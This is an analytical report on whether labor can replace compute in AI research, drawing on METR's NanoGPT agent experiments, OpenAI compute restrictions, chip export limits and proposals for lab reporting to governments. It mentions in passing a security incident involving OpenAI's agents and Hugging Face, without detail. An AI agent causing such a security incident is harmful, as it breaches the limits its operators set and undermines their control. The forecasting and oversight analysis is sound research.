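One of the NanoGPT contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Most of Forethought's interviewees thought nearly the opposite about their own work. The cost of experiments can explain the difference. A NanoGPT test run of 85 seconds on eight chips takes about 0.2 chip-hours, which costs roughly 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, that is about nine seconds of a contributor's time. Compute is unlikely to be the bottleneck when experiments are this cheap, but a frontier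 lab might need millions of dollars of compute to learn whether a change to pre-training helps.

Both answers are compatible with the same σ because, when σ is below 1, the scarce input limits progress, and that input is labor in one setting and compute in the other. So we can infer the current mix of inputs from an accurate statement about today's bottleneck, but not how easily one input replaces the other.

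An experiment on NanoGPT could still inform forecasts for some kinds of frontier research. METR expects that researchers can often use little compute to test improvements to the later stages of training, the methods for drawing out a model's abilities and the efficiency of running it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most in such areas, and less with model architecture, where tests need more compute. They also show why rapid gains in the areas where AI helps most may not last. Suppose two processes each use half of a lab's training compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute use falls by 45 percent. Even if that process became infinitely efficient, the total would fall by only 50 percent. A σ measured where tests need little compute could therefore be too high for research as a whole.

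METR's method also needs a score that everyone agrees on in advance, which much of AI research lacks. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the best agents' ideas good enough to merge, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, most of them small changes to a few settings. Such an agent replaces thought with experiments, so a two-by-two test of it might show a trade-off that doesn't apply to researchers looking for new designs.

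But work on small problems sometimes produces important results. For example, frontier labs adopted the Muon optimizer, which came from the speedrun. A better experiment would make each team's compute budget cover the later tests at larger sizes, and would count only the ideas that pass them. It would cost much more than $44,000, but it would measure the kind of progress the forecasts are about.

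### When OpenAI lost access to compute

Labs sometimes run a crude version of the experiment by accident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it tightened its controls because of a security incident involving its agents and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and because of early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The resulting restrictions cut the compute available to some research for reasons unrelated to how promising that research was.

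The clearest case followed the restrictions of August 7, when Astra-class reinforcement learning lost 59.2 percent of its chips and other models gained enough to offset about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI describes this shift as consistent with substitution, and it is. But the compute moved from Astra experiments to experiments on other models, and these figures don't show labor replacing compute.

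OpenAI's figures imply that total compute for the reinforcement learning in its analysis fell by only about 2 percent. With equal weights on labor and compute, a lab needs 2 to 3 percent more labor to make up for that loss whether σ is 0.4 or 1, so no one could distinguish between these values of σ using data on OpenAI's research as a whole.

The loss was large enough to be informative about Astra-class research on its own. With 41 percent of its former compute, that research would need about 2.5 times the labor to keep its pace if σ were 1, and about 4 times if σ were 0.71. If σ were 0.4, no amount of labor would be enough. If Astra researchers had kept answering questions at the same rate by adding hours and agents, without help from experiments on other models, that would be evidence against a σ as low as 0.4.

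Checking this would require OpenAI to publish each team's hours of human work, spending on research inference, chip-hours by class of model, and number of results that later went into a model, both before and after August 7. It would also have to say which Astra questions the teams moved to other models, since those experiments still used compute. Its figures cover only chip allocation for reinforcement learning.

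Even with those data, the episode would be hard to interpret. Teams that worked on other models aren't a clean comparison group, because they gained chips while the Astra teams lost them. The new rules also required Astra to run in more secure environments, which may have slowed people down as well as limiting their compute. And between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs that tested new safety and security measures, so some of the work that stopped in August was probably not ordinary research.

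In an earlier shock in the same series, on July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. This is closer to what the test requires, because the chips didn't simply move to other models within the same kind of work. But the rebuilding took up researchers' time, so the shock also reduced the labor available for research. When both inputs fall, it is hard to tell from a drop in output how well one replaces the other.

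Both shocks also lasted only days or weeks. At best, data from them could give an estimate of the short-run σ, on which the fixed-parameter and adaptive accounts can agree. A lab that expects another restriction could record every team's inputs and results in advance. It could also choose at random which teams get chips back first, which would make the recovery a proper experiment at little extra cost.

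### Export limits as a longer shock

Limits on chip exports last long enough for labs to adapt their methods. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes compute scarcer for Chinese labs than for American ones. If labor can increasingly replace compute, Chinese labs should have had a reason and the time to learn how to replace it. Their experimental compute per unit of labor should have fallen further behind that of American labs, even if chips became no scarcer, while their research kept pace with American research.

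The best-known apparent case of substitution may be another case of copying. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists as an open question how DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. DeepSeek already knew that a model like o1 was possible, which OpenAI had to discover. Using less compute to train a model also doesn't mean using less for the experiments behind it.

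If a chip shortage had led Chinese companies to replace experiments with thinking, while their final training runs still needed full compute, experiments should take up a smaller share of their research compute than at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues consider the shares similar, which is evidence against a large shift of this kind. The evidence is weak because a company short of chips can also train a smaller final model, which would leave the split unchanged.

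Estimating σ from differences in compute use also requires knowing what each lab pays for compute and labor. Suppose export limits make chips effectively four times as expensive for a Chinese lab as for an American one. With equal wages, the American lab would use 1.7 times as much compute per unit of labor if σ were 0.4, and 4 times as much if σ were 1. If the Chinese lab's researchers also cost half as much, the ratios would be 2.3 and 8. An observer who saw the ratio of 2.3 but assumed equal wages would estimate σ at 0.6 instead of 0.4. The true price of a restricted chip is even harder to observe than wages, since labs may have stockpiled chips, rented them abroad or bought Chinese ones.

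Comparing Chinese labs with each other would remove some of these differences. When export rules change, labs that depend on the newly restricted chips lose more compute than labs that already use other chips, but both groups hire from the same pool of researchers and can copy the same foreign models. If the first group kept up with the second for several years using less experimental compute and more labor, copying could not easily explain it. The comparison would still require data on each lab's yearly spending on experiments, research inference and pay, starting before the rules changed.

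## Judging whether the signs can arrive in time to change a forecast

Measuring how much research speeds up once AI systems do most of it could settle the dispute over σ, but by then there would be little left to forecast. An earlier sign is useful only if the fixed-parameter and adaptive accounts predict different readings for it, and if the data are available before people make the decisions that depend on the forecast.

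### Why the pace of progress is a late sign

The table gives the pace of research that the CES formula predicts as labor grows, with compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally. All figures are multiples of today's values.

| Labor | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |

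With twice today's labor, the three paces are within about 2 percent of each other. With ten times the labor, the highest exceeds the lowest by 29 percent, but an observer would also have to know how much labor had grown, because a pace of 2.4 fits both ten times the labor at ρ = −0.4 and six times the labor at ρ = 0. With a thousand times the labor, even a tenfold error in measuring it could not lead an observer to mistake ρ = −0.4 for ρ = 0. But people would then supply only a tiny part of the labor, and automation would be nearly complete.

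OpenAI's recent figures are still in the range where research would speed up by similar amounts at ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0. In October 2026 its researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Nobody knows how much cognitive labor that added. If it raised the total by half and compute stayed fixed, research would speed up by 21 percent at ρ = −0.4 and 22 percent at ρ = 0. If it quadrupled the total, research would run at 1.8 and 2.0 times its earlier pace. Measures of progress are too rough to detect either difference. OpenAI's estimate of the yearly rise in capabilities is 17 percent higher than Epoch AI's, though the two cover somewhat different periods.

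Compute is also growing, which brings the predictions closer together. If compute grows 3.3-fold while labor grows tenfold, the three predicted paces are 5.4, 5.6 and 5.7, and the gap between highest and lowest shrinks from 29 to 6 percent. As long as labs keep adding chips at that rate, observers can learn very little about σ from the pace of research.

A disappointing pace could also come from a shortage of good ideas, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a shortage of compute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers, policy experts and forecasters compared their views of automated research. In one view, AI systems write the code and run the experiments, but people still have to come up with new research programs, so overall progress can't go much faster than they do. That may describe OpenAI today. Infobae reports that its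 researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every main idea they named for the two latest Astra models, although some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas together with the coding agent. Mistaking the cause would matter because, as Chan and colleagues point out, automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures of automation.

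An observer who tracks only capabilities could also make the opposite error, concluding that labor has failed to replace experiments when it has succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when training runs are large enough to use them. Plentiful labor could then produce many good algorithms with few extra experiments, but capabilities would still stall until there was enough training compute to use them.

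### Measuring the feedback loop instead

Cunningham and colleagues propose a quantity that could change before the pace does, which is how much each gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research. They follow the effect of that gain around a loop in which better models increase research effort, more effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next models better.

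They assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient, because both have grown about threefold a year. From Epoch AI's data they estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 15 percent gain adds about one point. If a one-point gain in turn raises research effort by 15 percent, it eventually leads to another one-point gain. If it raises effort by more than 15 percent, progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

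They estimate the actual response at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9 percent per point over the 16 points. At that rate, each point leads to slightly less than 0.6 of a further point, so the effect dies out.

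Both numbers could be much too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that research gains less than the engineers do because labor is only part of research. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would mean about 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if their other inputs stayed the same. A response of 9 percent would exceed that.

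Even an exact measurement of the response would not determine σ. In their model, the response is the effect of one point on the quality of AI labor, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to research inference. At the high end of the estimates they cite, one point adds 0.30 to the logarithm of AI labor, so a lab that spends half its research budget on inference has a response of 0.15, which equals the threshold. The table shows what happens next if AI does all the cognitive labor, the supply of that labor grows, and experimental compute stays fixed.

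| ρ | Response today | With 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| −0.2 | 15% | 12% | 6% |
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

All three rows start at the same value, so today's reading fits any of them. The trend is more informative, but the response also rises as AI systems learn to do more research tasks, and this rise could hide a decline caused by scarce compute.

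The calibration is still useful for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but much less useful for predicting how long one would last. It also depends on the share of spending that goes to research inference, for which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data.

### How many observations a change in σ would take

Suppose σ was 0.7 and a forecaster wants to know whether it has risen to 1. The usual standard is a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise. To meet it, the rise of 0.3 must be at least 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate, so the standard error can be at most about 0.11.

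Whitfill and Wu report a standard error of 0.34 for their raw-compute estimate, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so reaching 0.11 would take about ten times as many observations starting from 0.34, and almost forty times as many starting from 0.66. The test would need roughly 270 to 1,000 firm-years instead of their 27, or about 70 to 250 years of annual data from four labs.

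Their estimate for near-frontier experiments has smaller standard errors, 0.18 and 0.42. By the same calculation, the test would need about 70 to 410 firm-years. But that regression ends up leaving out experimental compute, so its greater precision doesn't help much.

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions, and most of them make the task look easier than it is:

- It treats the earlier value of 0.7 as known. If the forecaster has to estimate σ equally well before and after the change, the total number of observations quadruples.
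- It treats every observation as independent. Monthly figures would give twelve times as many data points as annual ones, but a lab's budget in May is mostly its budget in April.
- It covers only random error. If a lab changes what it counts as an experiment, more data will make the wrong answer more precise.
- It assumes that σ jumps to its new value. If σ rises gradually, the average over the later period will be below 1 and harder to tell from 0.7.

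A rise in σ from 0.4 to 1 is twice as large, so detecting it takes a quarter as many observations. Doubling the range of relative prices on a logarithmic scale also cuts the number needed to a quarter. AI labor is getting cheaper so quickly that future data could easily cover a wider range than the data up to 2024. But research methods are changing quickly in the same years, and biased technical change can look like a change in σ.

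Observers probably can't get a decisive estimate from the ordinary behavior of a few labs before automation is far along. Randomized experiments are more likely to produce one in time.

### Ranking the signs against a deadline

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. They also cite an August 2025 survey in which experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and superforecasters 8 percent, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Clark's prediction is about automating research and the survey was about accelerating progress, so someone could accept both. A low σ would be one reason to do so.

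To affect plans for March 2028, a sign should be readable by about the end of 2027. If companies publish their annual accounts a few months after the year ends, the 2026 accounts will be the last to arrive in time. Tracking ideas takes even longer. An observer who wants to follow each idea for 18 months before March 2028 can use only ideas that produced their first results by September 2026. Prediction tests and experiments with agents are much faster, since researchers can repeat them whenever a new model comes out.

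The ranking below is a judgment based on each sign's weaknesses. It gives the most weight to how well a sign distinguishes the two accounts, because an early sign that fits both equally well can't change the forecast.

| Sign | Power to separate the accounts | Lead time | Availability | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated agent experiments that vary labor and compute separately | High for small problems, unknown for frontier research | Long | Outsiders can run small versions | Low if the plan is public beforehand |
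| Validation compute per adopted idea | Medium, higher if it drops below the predicted floor | Short | Internal records | Medium, by leaving out tests |
| Accuracy of small runs in predicting large ones | Medium | Long | Public for small models only | Medium, by leaving out misses |
| Spending on experiments, research inference and pay | Medium | Medium if quarterly, short if annual | Internal, with some totals in company filings | Medium, by relabeling costs |
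| Sudden losses of compute | Medium, for short-run σ only | Unpredictable | Internal records | Low |
| Managers' estimates | Low | Long | Requires a lab's cooperation | High |
| Share of experimental compute in small runs | Low | Medium | Internal records | Medium |
| Time from first result to frontier use | Low | Short | Public for open models | Medium, by delaying publication |
| Spending on agents and research tools | Very low | Long | Partly public | High |
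| Pace of capability gains | Very low until late | None | Public | Medium |

Toner and colleagues prioritize their indicators differently. They mark researchers' impressions and measurements of research progress as especially valuable and feasible to collect, and the distribution of spending as neither. That suits their question of how far AI has taken over research, but a researcher's impression that agents help a great deal is consistent with both accounts of σ. They also suggest comparing the compute used for AI-designed experiments with the compute used for human-designed ones. This would show how much a lab trusts its agents' judgment, but both are experimental compute, so a shift from one to the other would not save any.

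A recent survey at OpenAI shows why managers' estimates rank low. To keep their coding agents for three months, staff would give up 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount (median answers). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the number of respondents as 101. The answers show that these researchers value agents highly, and they suggest that losing 30 percent of compute hurts about as much as losing 40 percent of staff. If people and compute are the only inputs, that fits a σ of 1 with a weight of 0.59 on compute, but also a σ of 0.4 with a weight of 0.62. Asking about larger cuts would barely help distinguish the two, because the headcount cut that matches a 60 percent loss of compute is 73 percent in the first case and 69 percent in the second.

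Spending on agents appears early and is easy to report, but it ranks near the bottom of the signs because a lab could double it without replacing a single experiment. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, 62 percent more than in September.

### Saying in advance what would count against each account

More data may not end the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could each explain away contrary evidence. For example, one person might see current models' trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while another could reply that the models only need better software tools and will soon catch up.

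Both sides in the dispute over σ could also explain away evidence against their view. If σ doesn't rise, defenders of the adaptive account can say that researchers need more time to adapt. If it does rise, defenders of the fixed-parameter account can say that compute has become more productive or that earlier studies measured the short-run σ. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree on tests, thresholds and dates before seeing the results.

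Suppose the fixed-parameter account puts σ at about 0.7. It should lose support if a second round of agent experiments, with the same model and with agents allowed to keep their notes and tools, yields a σ of 1 or more with a standard error of about 0.1. It should also lose support if validation compute per adopted idea falls well below 18 percent of its starting level, which is roughly the floor for that σ. Before making that comparison, the observer would have to adjust the floor for better prediction. For instance, if small runs have become twice as informative, the floor drops to about 9 percent.

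It would be evidence against the adaptive account if agents worked for six months with plentiful labor and little compute, and σ ended within 0.1 of its starting value. It would also be evidence against the account if labs' spending on experiments kept rising relative to labor for a year or more after the price of AI labor leveled off. Weaker evidence against it would be two more generations of models in which extra reasoning improves predictions of experiments no more than it does now.

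Six months is generous if AI researchers can adapt in days or weeks, as Davidson suggested. Someone who thinks adaptation takes five years could reject the test, but they could not then cite adaptation as a reason to expect a higher σ by March 2028.

The two sides should also agree on which evidence would support neither view. This includes growth in agent use, a record number of experiments and faster adoption of ideas. It also includes any experiment with a standard error of 0.3, however encouraging its central estimate looks.

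### Updating the forecast

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one account over another. Here it is the probability of the result under the adaptive account divided by its probability under the fixed-parameter account. If a forecaster thinks a sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing under the adaptive account and a 40 percent chance under the fixed-parameter account, the ratio is 1.5 when the sign appears. The forecaster then multiplies the current odds in favor of the adaptive account by 1.5 to get the new odds.

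Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds on the adaptive account and sees three signs. Validation compute per idea has fallen (likelihood ratio 1.5), small runs predict large ones better than before (1.5), and labs use less compute in large experiments for each improvement they adopt (2). If the signs are independent, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 2, or 4.5 to 1, and the probability of the adaptive account rises from 50 to 82 percent.

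But one new forecasting method could have produced all three signs. It would improve predictions, and labs would then skip some tests and run fewer large experiments. In that case the three signs reflect a single event, and the forecaster should count only the strongest ratio, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The right answer is probably between 67 and 82 percent, depending on how much the signs have in common.

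The effect on a forecast is smaller than the change in those percentages. Suppose a forecaster gives a software intelligence explosion a 5 percent chance under the fixed-parameter account and a 40 percent chance under the adaptive account. If the forecaster considers the two accounts equally likely, the overall chance is about 22 percent. It rises to 28 percent if the three signs have one cause and to 34 percent if they are independent. To become more than 95 percent sure of the adaptive account, the forecaster would need five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Five would be hard to find because almost all the signs depend on the same few labs and new models.

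Not seeing a sign is also evidence, provided someone looked for it. In the 60-and-40 example, the sign's absence has a likelihood ratio of 40 to 60, or 0.67, which lowers a 50 percent probability to 40 percent. But when a lab publishes nothing about its large experiments, the forecaster can't conclude that they stayed the same.

### Who could obtain the data

Outsiders get most of their information from voluntary reports. OpenAI published two on research acceleration within about ten weeks in late 2026, so a lab can release such figures several times a year. It also argues that governments should require labs to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Its reports give detailed figures on agents' use and success rates but not the split between experiments and research inference. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that agents' success rates may have risen partly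 because researchers changed which tasks they delegated.

Toner and colleagues give reasons to expect gaps in voluntary reporting. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting this information, much of it is commercially sensitive, and they may release the parts that help them attract investment.

Companies' safety frameworks use different criteria. Under OpenAI's, a model reaches the "High" level of self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with a 2024 baseline. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would prefer the latest internal model to a 2024 model plus such an engineer's help. The poll is strong evidence that AI can replace some human labor, but a lab could pass this threshold at any value of σ.

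The more sensitive figures could go in the confidential reports to governments that Chan and colleagues propose. Toner and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, with detailed reports for the government and general ones for everyone else. They suggest the US government could start with voluntary partnerships through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and use the Defense Production Act or a new law if it needed to compel reports.

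Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already share information willingly and informally. A legal duty to share it could give company lawyers more control over what to share, and it could lock in a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. That is a drawback for a question as unsettled as the value of σ. But forecasters need the same figures from every lab over several periods, and informal conversations are unlikely to produce them.

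Current laws require little of this. Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) nor the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI did much to reveal how far AI had automated AI research. The California law requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A developer could meet that requirement without disclosing how much compute it uses for experiments or research inference. Chan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the models it covers. That would help an observer compare experiments with frontier training runs, but it doesn't reveal how much compute the experiments used. The act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

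SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, so an employee could reveal an extreme development. But whistleblowing can't replace regular accounts, because an employee is unlikely to take a personal risk to report that the spending ratio has fallen from 4 to 3.

Governments would also have to check the figures. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they feared intervention, and suggest that independent organizations corroborate the results or collect the data themselves under a common protocol. For σ, auditors would most need to ensure that every report defines an experiment, a final run and research inference the same way.

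If four labs began reporting quarterly at the start of 2027, a government would have 16 observations by early 2028. The regression needs at least 270, but 16 would be enough to check some of the predictions both sides had made in advance, such as whether validation compute per idea had fallen below its floor. Each quarter of delay would remove one of the four readings from each lab, starting with the earliest, which is the closest to a baseline from before agents took over much of the work.
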